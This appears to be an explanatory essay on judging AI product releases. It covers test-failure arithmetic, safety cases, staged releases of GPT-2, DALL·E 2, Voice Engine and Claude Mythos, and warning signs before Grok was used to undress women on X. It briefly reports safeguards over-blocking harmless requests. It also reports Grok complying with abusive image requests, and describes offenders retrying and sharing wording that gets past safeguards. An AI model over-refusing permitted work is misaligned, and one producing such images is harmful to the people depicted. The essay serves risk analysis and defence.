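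The September card describes a promising change for photo editing. OpenAI now examines the uploaded picture and the instruction together. A holiday photograph and a request for swimwear are each harmless alone, but the combination may be an attempt to humiliate somebody.

ChatGPT doesn't post its pictures publicly, so outsiders can't check these rates against later misuse. Even if no public scandal followed, that would be weak evidence that the safeguards had worked.

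### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfect test score leaves room for a great deal of harm in a popular product. If a system fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean run of 3,000 tests therefore rules out rates above about 0.1% at 95% confidence, but nothing lower. Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*:

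highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure

Grok's account posted about 4.6 million images in 11 days. If a product made that many images with a failure rate of 0.1%, about 4,600 of them would be harmful. The true number could also be zero, since 0.1% is only the highest rate that fits the test result. To lower the upper limit to ten harmful images, a developer would need about 1.4 million tests without a failure.

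This calculation holds only if the tests resemble a random sample of the requests the product will receive. Most red-team prompts are far nastier than ordinary requests, so their failure rate exaggerates the share of all outputs that will be harmful. OpenAI says in both image cards that its figures don't represent ordinary use.

They can also make the product look safer than it is. Suppose the 3,000 clean tests covered 30 kinds of abuse, with 100 tests of each, and users then concentrated on one kind. Only 100 of the tests would be relevant, and by the rule of three, 100 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate as high as 3%. At that rate, a million requests of that kind would produce 30,000 harmful pictures. Grok's users shifted in this way within days of Musk's bikini post.

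Offenders also try again. If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, independently each time, someone who makes 50 attempts has about a 39% chance of at least one success. That person can then share the wording that worked with a thousand others. Their requests are no longer independent because they use the same wording, so a low average failure rate gives little protection once a reliable method is circulating.

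### From test results to a decision to release

A failure rate of 1% isn't enough for a manager to decide whether to launch. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the exercise. A *safety case* links the test results to the launch decision. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, in which evidence supports smaller claims and those support a broad one.

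*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The main claim is that, with safeguards in place, the assistant will not add more than a fixed amount of expected harm. Experts write requests that represent what an offender would need, and a red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer measures how long each tester takes, as well as whether they succeed. Testers keep their accounts when they do something that would have got them banned, but the developer adds to their time however long an offender would need to get back in.

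An *uplift model* then converts that time into expected harm. In simplified form,

added harm = attempts per year × harm per success × (chance of success with the protected assistant − chance of success without any assistant)

Suppose 20 people a year attempt a serious crime that needs 60 answers from the assistant. Without safeguards, a person can get two answers a day, finish in 30 days and then have a 10% chance of success. If half of the 20 are willing to work that long, one succeeds each year on average. Now suppose the red team takes an extra half-day to get each answer past the safeguards. The job then takes 60 days, and if only a tenth of the 20 would persist, the average falls to 0.2 successes a year. If 0.1 successes a year would have happened without the assistant, and each success does $10 million of damage, the assistant adds $1 million of expected harm a year. A company that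 accepts up to $2 million of added harm a year could release it.

All these numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the share of offenders who would persist for 60 days, which the red team can't measure. If that share were three-tenths, there would be 0.6 successes a year and $5 million of added harm. The company would then have to hold the product back, even though the safeguards and test results were the same. Clymer and colleagues would estimate offenders' persistence by surveying experts, and they describe their model's inputs as highly uncertain.

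The case also assumes that offenders are novices with less than $30,000, and that a serious attempt takes them more than two weeks. It assumes they make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and only spend longer on each. The testers must be more skilled than these novices and have strong incentives to succeed. These assumptions exclude the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in 2025, and probably ShinyHunters.

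The argument also has to hold after launch, when many more people start looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing, buy or reward reports of new faults, and correct a dangerous product within a month. In a simulation where the safeguards suddenly stopped working, a month was fast enough because the crime was slow to carry out and the risk took three months to pass the limit.

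Clymer and colleagues recognise that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Undressing somebody in a photograph takes one request and perhaps a minute. Making it take an hour would put off impulsive users, but it might not deter someone with a grudge. Having a month to respond would not have helped on X, where Grok's users made millions of pictures in less than two weeks.

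## Staged and restricted release

Testers cannot show how large numbers of users will behave, but in a staged release the developer controls how many people can use the product. In a restricted release, the developer may never open the product to everyone, or may leave out the part it is worried about.

A company that runs its model on its own computers can give users access one at a time, take that access away, and switch features on or off. Anderljung and Hazell note that these controls may require the company to run the model itself, because people who have a model's files can often disable the controls. A developer that publishes the files can stage the release only by publishing a weaker version of the model first.

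| Form | What the developer can learn | What should open the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | what the model can do in the company's own tests | safeguards that hold up against a red team |
| Preset outputs only, such as a few actors' voices | whether the product works and people want it | a reliable consent check for new voices or faces |
| Trusted partners | unplanned honest uses, and faults in daily work | safeguards that work without a contract behind them |
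| Identity checks | who applies, and which honest people fail the check | few verified accounts stolen or abused |
| Waiting list | how ordinary users behave | an abuse rate that staff could still handle at the next stage's size |
| Usage limits | which accounts behave unusually | no rise in abuse when a random group gets higher limits |

The last column describes what a careful developer could ask for. The companies below rarely set themselves conditions this specific.

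### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user typed, but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million *parameters*, the numbers a model learns in training. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the time between releases allowed for study of the risks and benefits as the models grew.

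Over those nine months, OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 and for people writing code or instructions to enable it. It found only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. It also expected misuse to become more likely as such models wrote more coherently. The lack of observed misuse was therefore evidence about GPT-2, but only weak evidence about later models. Hundreds of people tried to misuse the next model, GPT-3.

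In a study by OpenAI's research partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small final increase of 0.19 points as a reason to release the largest version. But the 774-million version was public only because OpenAI had released it in August. Compared with the 355-million version, the largest scored 0.84 points higher, more than four times the increase OpenAI cited.

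Two other findings counted against releasing the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It had also said then that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plans. OpenAI may well have been right to go ahead, partly because researchers needed the model to build better detectors. But because it never said how bad a finding would have to be, nobody outside the company could have said what result would have stopped the release.

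By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five other groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Larger models were public by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need such examples when the stakes were higher. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had staged the release of a similar model, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

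### DALL·E 2 and photographs of real people

OpenAI ran DALL·E 2, its image generator, on its own computers, so it could let users in gradually. It admitted 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people in April 2022 and began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list in May. In July it began charging and added more than a million users. By September, when it dropped the waiting list, 1.5 million people were making more than two million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

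OpenAI relaxed its restrictions on faces on a separate schedule. At first, it blocked uploads of realistic faces and asked users not to share lifelike faces that the model had invented. It dropped the request in June, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reported, and the block in September. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* lists the uses OpenAI had in mind. A reconstructive surgeon wanted to show patients possible results, film-makers wanted to edit scenes, and many people wanted to try on clothes or hairstyles. Users had to have the consent of anyone pictured, but this rule depends on users' honesty, as do the ticked boxes on voice-cloning sites.

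The preview had produced a real measurement of misuse. By mid-May, Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported, users had made over three million images, and OpenAI's system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those that users downloaded or shared. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags:

0.05% × 30% = 0.015%, or about one image in 6,700

Even if users had downloaded or shared all three million, that would come to at most about 450 violations, not counting any that the system failed to flag.

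This is more than most companies publish, but OpenAI could learn very little from it about the change it made in September. The preview rejected photographs of real people, so OpenAI could not use it to measure how often users would abuse them. OpenAI could have tested its improved detection by opening face editing to a few thousand randomly chosen users for a month and counting the confirmed abuses before giving access to the other million and a half.

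### The arithmetic of a small pilot

The arithmetic of rare failures in testing also applies to rare abusers in a pilot. If one user in 10,000 is abusive, the chance that a pilot with *n* users includes at least one abuser is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Users | Expected abusers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
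| 1,000,000 | 100 | almost certain |

At an invented rate of one abuser per 10,000 users, a company would expect to meet only one across a thousand pilots with ten users each. At DALL·E 2's pace of 1,000 new users a week, it would need 30 weeks for a 95% chance of meeting at least one. OpenAI kept to that pace for about two months, which would have brought in fewer than 10,000 people, and then admitted a million. At the invented rate, that raised the expected number of abusers from about one to 100.

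DALL·E 2's preview caught some violations because each person made many images and the content policy covered much more than serious abuse. Small pilots can measure common, minor rule-breaking well enough, but they are bad at finding the rare user who wants to humiliate a colleague or defraud a pensioner.

Limiting early access to chosen partners makes the problem worse, because the chance that a company with a contract, a reputation and a named contact at the developer will attempt fraud is much lower than one in 10,000. Even from a pilot with a thousand such partners, a developer would learn little about how the public would behave. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral third party decide who gets early access. This would bring in a wider range of uses and protect outside auditors, who may otherwise fear losing access if they publish unflattering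 results. But a third party wouldn't knowingly admit fraudsters either. A random draw from a waiting list comes closer to the real mix of users, though it still misses abuse that spreads by imitation, as the undressing of women on X did after Musk's post.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI built Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, in late 2022. It used the model to let ChatGPT speak in September 2023, and in November it gave outside developers six voices recorded by professional actors, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). The model could already copy anyone's voice, but customers could use only the preset voices.

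The next stage was smaller than OpenAI had planned. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), drawing on a TechCrunch report, says the company had intended to open voice cloning to 100 developers on 7 March 2024. It postponed the launch and on 29 March announced a preview instead. Sumability's *OpenAI Cautiously Releases Powerful Voice Cloning Tool* puts the number of developers in the preview at around ten. The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use.

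Those terms prevented most of the misuse that a wide release would bring, so the preview provided little evidence about it. The preview did show how the tool could help honest users. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes doctors who restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using the soundtrack of a video she had made for a school project. A tool that required 20 minutes of clean speech would have been useless to her.

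In the same post, OpenAI said that anyone releasing such technology broadly, including OpenAI itself, should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice to the service. It also called for a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

A year later the tool was still available only to selected partners. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access for businesses, but only for "eligible customers". The same restriction applied in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) told developers who wanted a custom voice to contact the sales team.

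Approved customers now submit two recordings: the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence, and the sample to copy. The request fails if the speaker departs from the script, and the voices in the two recordings must match. Each organisation can make at most 20 voices this way. These checks go a long way towards meeting OpenAI's first condition, and are much stricter than asking customers to tick a box. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has met the second, a no-go list, because its guide for developers doesn't mention one. Like Descript's spoken statement, the consent sentence would exclude people such as the girl with the brain tumour, unless OpenAI made an exception for them.

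OpenAI has opened a related feature to all its developer customers, who can create a new voice without any recording by describing it in words, such as a warm adult with an American accent. The guide forbids requests to imitate a named person. That should rule out most scam calls in a grandchild's voice, but a scammer posing as a bank employee could still use a described voice, as they could a preset one.

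### VASA-1 and the portraits in Copilot

Microsoft withheld the talking-face model presented in *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The Stack reported that the model was fast enough for live conversation on a desktop computer with a single high-end graphics card. Microsoft said it would release no demonstration, product or further technical details until it was "certain that the technology will be used responsibly" and in line with regulation. A year earlier, Meta had withheld Voicebox, a speech model that needed only two seconds of audio.

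No test could establish the certainty that Microsoft set as its condition for release, and the company did not name one that would come close. Instead, in autumn 2025 it launched a restricted trial of Copilot Portraits, which gives its chatbot an animated face. VASA-1 drives the animation, according to Gülen's *Microsoft Copilot tests portraits using VASA-1 AI* (2025). Users choose from a set of 40 faces, so they cannot upload a picture of someone they know. Microsoft deliberately made the faces stylised instead of photorealistic. Its *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* adds that the trial was open only to some adults in Canada, Britain and the United States, with time limits per session and per day.

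For voices and faces, preset outputs look like the best trade-off of the six forms. They withhold the victim's likeness, which impersonation requires, without limiting most honest users of a chatbot. They don't work for a dubbing studio or a patient who has lost her voice, because those customers need to copy a particular person.

### When rivals sell the same thing

When OpenAI announced the preview of Voice Engine, fraudsters could already clone voices with other companies' tools. ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning for over a year, and Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024) noted that several start-ups offered it, some of them to the public.

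Stable Diffusion undercut OpenAI's ban on photographs of real people in the same way, since users of its early versions could switch off the safety filter with almost no effort. VASA-1's exclusivity is harder to assess. Seven months after Microsoft's paper, *JoyVASA* (2024), which cites it, described another way to animate a portrait from speech. That shows researchers elsewhere were working on the same problem, though not that they matched Microsoft's quality. Microsoft had also published its general method, so it mainly withheld the finished tool.

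Voice Engine would probably have added little to what a determined fraudster could already do. It might have led to more casual abuse, because it would have been cheap and ChatGPT had given OpenAI's products an enormous audience. At the reported price of $15 per million characters, a 30-second plea for bail money, about 450 characters long, would have cost less than a cent. BGR argued on these grounds that OpenAI was right to wait, but conceded that voice-cloning scams had spread without OpenAI's help. Nobody can count the casual abuse that waiting prevented, just as nobody can count the abuse that MyHeritage prevented by leaving speech out of Deep Nostalgia.

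Withholding a product can also give other people time to prepare. When it previewed the technology, OpenAI urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. It also recommended educating the public about deceptive audio and developing better ways to trace recordings to their source. It had begun showing the technology to policymakers in the summer of 2023. Giving people time to prepare is the best argument for delaying a release even if rivals go ahead, because a bank that drops voice checks is protected against voices cloned with any company's product.

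The argument for delay depends on whether banks acted, and OpenAI's account gives little reason to assume they did. When OpenAI repeated its advice in June 2024 that banks drop voice checks, it named no bank that had done so and set no target, such as the share of large banks that should drop them before the next stage of release. Without such a target, a developer can't tell whether a delay is working or only postponing the problem.

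### Models that find software flaws

The restricted releases of 2026 are better documented. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic kept the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to around 50 organisations that build or protect important programs. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, judged the restriction necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

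The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large amount of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

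Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May people had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious:

- 1,587 of them (90.6%) were real
- 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and serious

Finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain these projects, and they had patched 75, or 14%. A fix took two weeks on average. Some maintainers, already swamped with poor machine-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. The figure is low partly because software makers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon. Still, it shows how much of their head start defenders had used, and the banks' case lacked a measurement of this kind. The next stage of release should therefore depend on the number of patches installed as well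 as on the developer's own safeguards.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, nobody else had either. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic now described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release" after months of work, but conceded that they sometimes blocked harmless requests.

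The two statements are seven days apart. The last tests may have come back well that week, but many of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still within their 90 days. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in recent testing Mythos had needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on an already public Windows flaw. An unpatched machine could therefore depend heavily on those safeguards. Anthropic offered vetted defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

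In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests, to people who could prove who they were. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what the model can do to checking who is using it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the programme. OpenAI also gave American and British government institutes access so they could test the model's abilities and safeguards.

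Identity checks suit security work because a filter can seldom distinguish a tester's request from a thief's. They also spare honest testers some refusals. The wider programme reaches small firms and independent researchers who did not get one of Anthropic's first 50 places, but it also creates more accounts worth stealing. At an invented rate of one compromised account per 1,000 each year, 50 partners would lose an average of one account every 20 years, while 5,000 verified users would lose five a year.

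None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos. This is consistent with the restrictions and safeguards having worked, but the report covers only abuse that Anthropic detected. The attackers also had little need for the stronger models, since they were breaking into organisations with older ones.

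## Warning signs that came before the misuse

Restricting access to a product gives its developer time to watch for misuse, provided someone knows the early signs. A *warning sign* is a dated fact that pointed to a misuse and was visible before the misuse spread. The *lead time* is the period between that date and the first documented misuse at scale, meaning misuse that reached hundreds of people or involved millions of dollars. The histories of voice cloning, image editing, face animation and coding assistants suggest seven kinds of warning sign.

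| Sign | What to look for | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The same abuse already exists in a slower form | court cases, victims' complaints, paid services | anyone |
| The input, skill or price needed drops sharply | shortest sample accepted, number of steps, cost per use | the developer before launch, anyone afterwards |
| Users ask for the harmful thing | share of requests that seek it, and share that the product fulfils | the developer, and outsiders only where requests are public |
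| Hobbyists or trolls adopt the tool | forum posts that share prompts, links or results | anyone |
| Staff or outsiders warn | internal messages, open letters, press reports | the company for staff warnings, anyone for public ones |
| Rivals have a safeguard that this product lacks | the same request tried on several products | anyone with an account on each |
| A new channel spreads the output | a button, reply or feed that publishes results | the developer before launch, anyone afterwards |

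Trolls are worth watching because they like to show off their results, whereas fraudsters hide theirs. Staff warnings usually stay inside the company unless an employee goes public, as Shane Jones did at Microsoft. If a model has open weights, even its developer can't see what users ask for.

### Grok before December 2025

All seven signs appeared before people used Grok to undress women in millions of images around New Year 2026, although one of the signs, the new channel, appeared only two days before the surge.

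The image generator added to Grok in August 2024 lacked safeguards that rivals already had. The Guardian reviewed pictures the tool had made of Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in lingerie. ChatGPT rejected such prompts. Only paying X subscribers could use Grok's tool at the time, but any of them could have noticed the difference by trying the same prompts in both products.

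The abuse of ordinary women's photographs became public the following spring. On 6 May 2025, *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported that Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had noticed users replying to women's posts by asking Grok to "remove her clothes". Newcombe wrote in Gizmodo that dozens of users seemed to be doing this and that the practice had apparently caught on first in Kenya. Grok refused to make anyone entirely nude, but it produced pictures of the women in lingerie or bikinis. It began refusing those requests too after the press coverage, so someone who checked a little later might have thought the problem was solved.

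*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites an interview with a person who had worked with Grok's image generator. This person had often come across requests to "undress" someone since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The investigation also mentions a post on X in June that drew attention to such edits of real women and got more than 27 million views.

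The 90% figure is one worker's impression, and the Post gives no count of requests to support it. Someone who reviews images to help train a model may also see an unusual selection of them. The figure is still plausible, since Grok produced sexualised images for 82% of prompts when Reuters reporters tested it the following January.

X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people who spoke to the Post. Two people also said that these teams struggled to find out which group at xAI to contact. X's filters usually found sexual images of children by comparing uploads with a database of known pictures, which a newly edited photograph would not match.

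In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and turns them into short videos. Its "spicy" setting could produce nudity. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025) summarises a test by Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, who got nude images of Swift without asking for them. The tool became free to all users two days after her report.

Fifteen campaign groups then wrote to American law enforcers. Their letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), is the closest thing to a misuse forecast in the public record. On 11 August, the groups had found that the "spicy" setting did not work on real photographs users uploaded. They warned that xAI could lift this limit at any moment, which would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

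The groups named the misuse, tied it to the product and said what would trigger it. They correctly predicted a torrent of abuse but were only partly right about how it would happen. The abuse in December came through edits to still photographs, mostly to put people in revealing clothes, rather than through the nude videos the groups had expected. Grok had already been making such edits in public replies in May, but the letter doesn't mention them. The groups also didn't estimate how likely xAI was to lift the limit.

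In September, twelve current and former xAI workers told Business Insider that they regularly encountered sexually explicit material at work, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse (Tangermann, *Grok's Populi*). Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told the publication that a company that did not firmly prohibit unpleasant material would have more borderline cases to police. Wayt, in *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk’s Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok*, reported that X had laid off half of its team of fewer than 20 engineers who built systems against spam and illegal content. In early December, three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving xAI.

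### How good the Grok evidence is

Several of these points rely on unnamed sources. The 90% estimate comes from one person. The account of warnings by X's safety staff and the claim that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025 each come from two people. *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, a CNN report by Gold, cites one source who said that Musk had pushed back against guardrails and another who said that staff had consistently raised concerns with him. X and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions, and xAI sent CNN only an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies."

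Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors they were neglecting safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could give a presentation on the subject to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). His claim concerns Grok's safety in general, so it supports the view that xAI received warnings but doesn't show that anyone warned about undressing in particular.

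Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. Virginia alleges that they removed industry-standard safeguards, and that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean under age. If so, the instructions were a warning sign that any outsider could read. But the lawsuits draw heavily on the same news investigations, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), so they are weak confirmation of the rest. The AI company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, responded that explicit images of real people made without consent had no place on X or in Grok, and that it adjusted its protections as abusers changed tactics.

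### How much notice the signs gave

The image-editing rows below concern Grok alone. Nudification websites had large numbers of customers well before it.

| Feature | Sign | Date of sign | First misuse at scale | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning | Speakers at a US government workshop predict family-emergency calls | January 2020 | unclear; the first official loss figure for AI fraud covers 2025 | unknown |
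| Voice cloning | 4chan users adopt a free tool | 29 January 2023 | fake Biden video with hundreds of thousands of views, February 2023 | a month at most |
| Image editing | DeepNude undresses women in photographs | 2019 | surge on X, 31 December 2025 | 6 to 7 years |
| Image editing | ChatGPT refuses pictures that Grok will make | August 2024 | surge on X, 31 December 2025 | 16 months |
| Image editing | Reporters find users asking Grok to undress women | 6 May 2025 | surge on X, 31 December 2025 | nearly 8 months |
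| Image editing | Fifteen groups warn about Grok Imagine | 14 August 2025 | surge on X, 31 December 2025 | 4½ months |
| Image editing | X adds an "edit image" option | 29 December 2025 | surge on X, 31 December 2025 | 2 days |
| Face animation | A security researcher warns that software can fake nods and blinks | December 2019 | Shanghai invoice fraud, reported March 2021 | 15 months at most |
| Coding assistants | OpenAI's researchers warn about more capable models and malware | mid-2021 | data theft from at least 17 organisations, summer 2025 | about 4 years |
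| Coding assistants | An unskilled seller offers ransomware made with Claude | January 2025 | data theft from at least 17 organisations, summer 2025 | about 6 months |

For Grok, the lead time is more than six years if counted from DeepNude and two days if counted from the edit option, so xAI's critics and defenders can each pick the sign that suits their case. The older signs were also less useful for predicting timing. Nobody in 2019 could have worked out from DeepNude that a chatbot would be undressing people on X in 2025.

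It is also uncertain when the misuse began. Common Sense Media (2026) reports that Grok's account posted sexual deepfakes of real people in the summer of 2025. If these were already numerous, the August letter came too late to count as a warning. In Shanghai, the fraudsters may have begun animating photographs before the researcher spoke. If the New Hampshire robocall counts as the first large misuse of voice cloning, the lead time after the 4chan clips was a year rather than a month.

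The same sign can also give some people more notice than others. X knew about the edit option while its engineers were building it, but users learned of it on the day it appeared. According to David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, putting editing tools into X in December let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale. The company could have asked about that risk before launch, when it already had the complaints from May and June.

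Outsiders could have read the ransomware seller's advertisements on criminal forums, but only Anthropic could see that Claude had written the difficult code. Anthropic disclosed his business and the data thefts in the same report, so his case gave outsiders no advance warning. An espionage group had also been using Claude for nine months when Anthropic reported on it that year, so serious misuse may have begun before the seller started advertising.

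X's official risk assessments gave no warning about Grok. The European Union requires very large online platforms to publish yearly assessments of the risks their services create. X had published three by December 2026, and none assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

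### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this *hindsight bias* in a 1975 paper (reprinted in a medical journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students a 150-word account of a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students also read a final sentence reporting one of the outcomes as true.

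Students who read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas without learning how it ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those told that the British won gave it 57%. A false ending also raised estimates, as students told that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among students told no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

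He also asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the account had mattered. One fact was that British officers had become cautious only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated its importance at 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The difference in ratings is the result that matters most for a list of warning signs, because somebody who knows about the surge on X will pick out the June post as important, although in June it was one of many posts that people were angry about.

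Fischhoff's further experiments suggested that people don't notice the change in their judgement, and so overestimate what they or others would have known beforehand. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat his work, with mixed results. One, with 890 participants, found a moderate effect, but two lesser-known attempts from 2024 and 2025 did not find it. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain.

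People may be able to correct for hindsight bias when asked. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome rated it 59% likely. When asked to judge as if they did not know it, they rated it 49% likely. But they may have lowered their estimates just to follow the instructions, without recovering what they would have thought had they not known the outcome.

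Records made before the misuse offer better protection against hindsight. The Guardian's comparison, the reports of May 2025 and the August letter all existed before anyone knew what would happen in December. The worker's 90% estimate and the accounts of warnings by X's safety staff became public afterwards, from people who already knew about the scandal. They may well be accurate, and an earlier report supports them. As Gold notes, The Information reported in November 2025 that X's staff feared Grok's image tool could spread illegal or harmful pictures. If a court ever obtains the internal messages, they would show how specific the warnings were.

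A warning can also sound more prescient when it is retold. According to Deepfake Watch, the Midas Project, one of the fifteen groups, said in January 2026 that it had warned xAI in August that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited". The August letter calls the product "essentially a 'nudify' app" in a passage about age checks, but it doesn't contain the phrase "waiting to be exploited". The group may have used those words elsewhere, but the August letter is still the right basis for judging its foresight.

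### Signs without the harm

A sign that appears before every scandal is of little use if it also appears before every harmless launch. Two ratios describe the problem:

false-alarm rate = harmless products with the sign ÷ all harmless products

chance of misuse = misused products with the sign ÷ all products with the sign

Misuse at scale is rare compared with the number of product launches, so a warning sign has to be rare among harmless products to be much use. In an invented example, companies launch 200 products and people misuse four of them at scale. A sign that appears in all four and in half of the other 196 has a false-alarm rate of 50%, and only 4 of the 102 products that show it, or about 4%, are misused. A sign that appears in three of the four and in ten of the others has a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and 3 of the 13 products that show it, or 23%, are misused.

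Nobody can calculate these ratios properly without a list of launches made before the results were known, but a few comparisons at least show which signs are common.

GPT-2 made deceptive text easier to produce. Its developer, OpenAI, warned about misuse but found only people talking about it. MyHeritage's Deep Nostalgia made it easy for millions of people to animate a face. The company had also worried about deepfakes, but the Shanghai fraudsters used a different app.

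ChatGPT and Gemini are closer comparisons to Grok. The bikini prompts on Reddit showed that the older abuse, the low cost, the requests and the enthusiastic users were all present. Yet neither product is known to have had a surge like the one on X. Both had stronger safeguards and no public replies. The warning signs appear to have been a false alarm for these products, but outsiders can't be sure because the chats are private.

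Existing abuse and a lower cost are present in every case in this small group, so they do little to distinguish one product from another. A missing safeguard seems more informative, but it can also give false alarms. Four of the voice-cloning services that Consumer Reports tested had little more than a checkbox as a safeguard, but reporters have linked only one of them, ElevenLabs, to the 4chan clips and the New Hampshire robocall. The other three may be false alarms, or fraudsters may be using them undetected.

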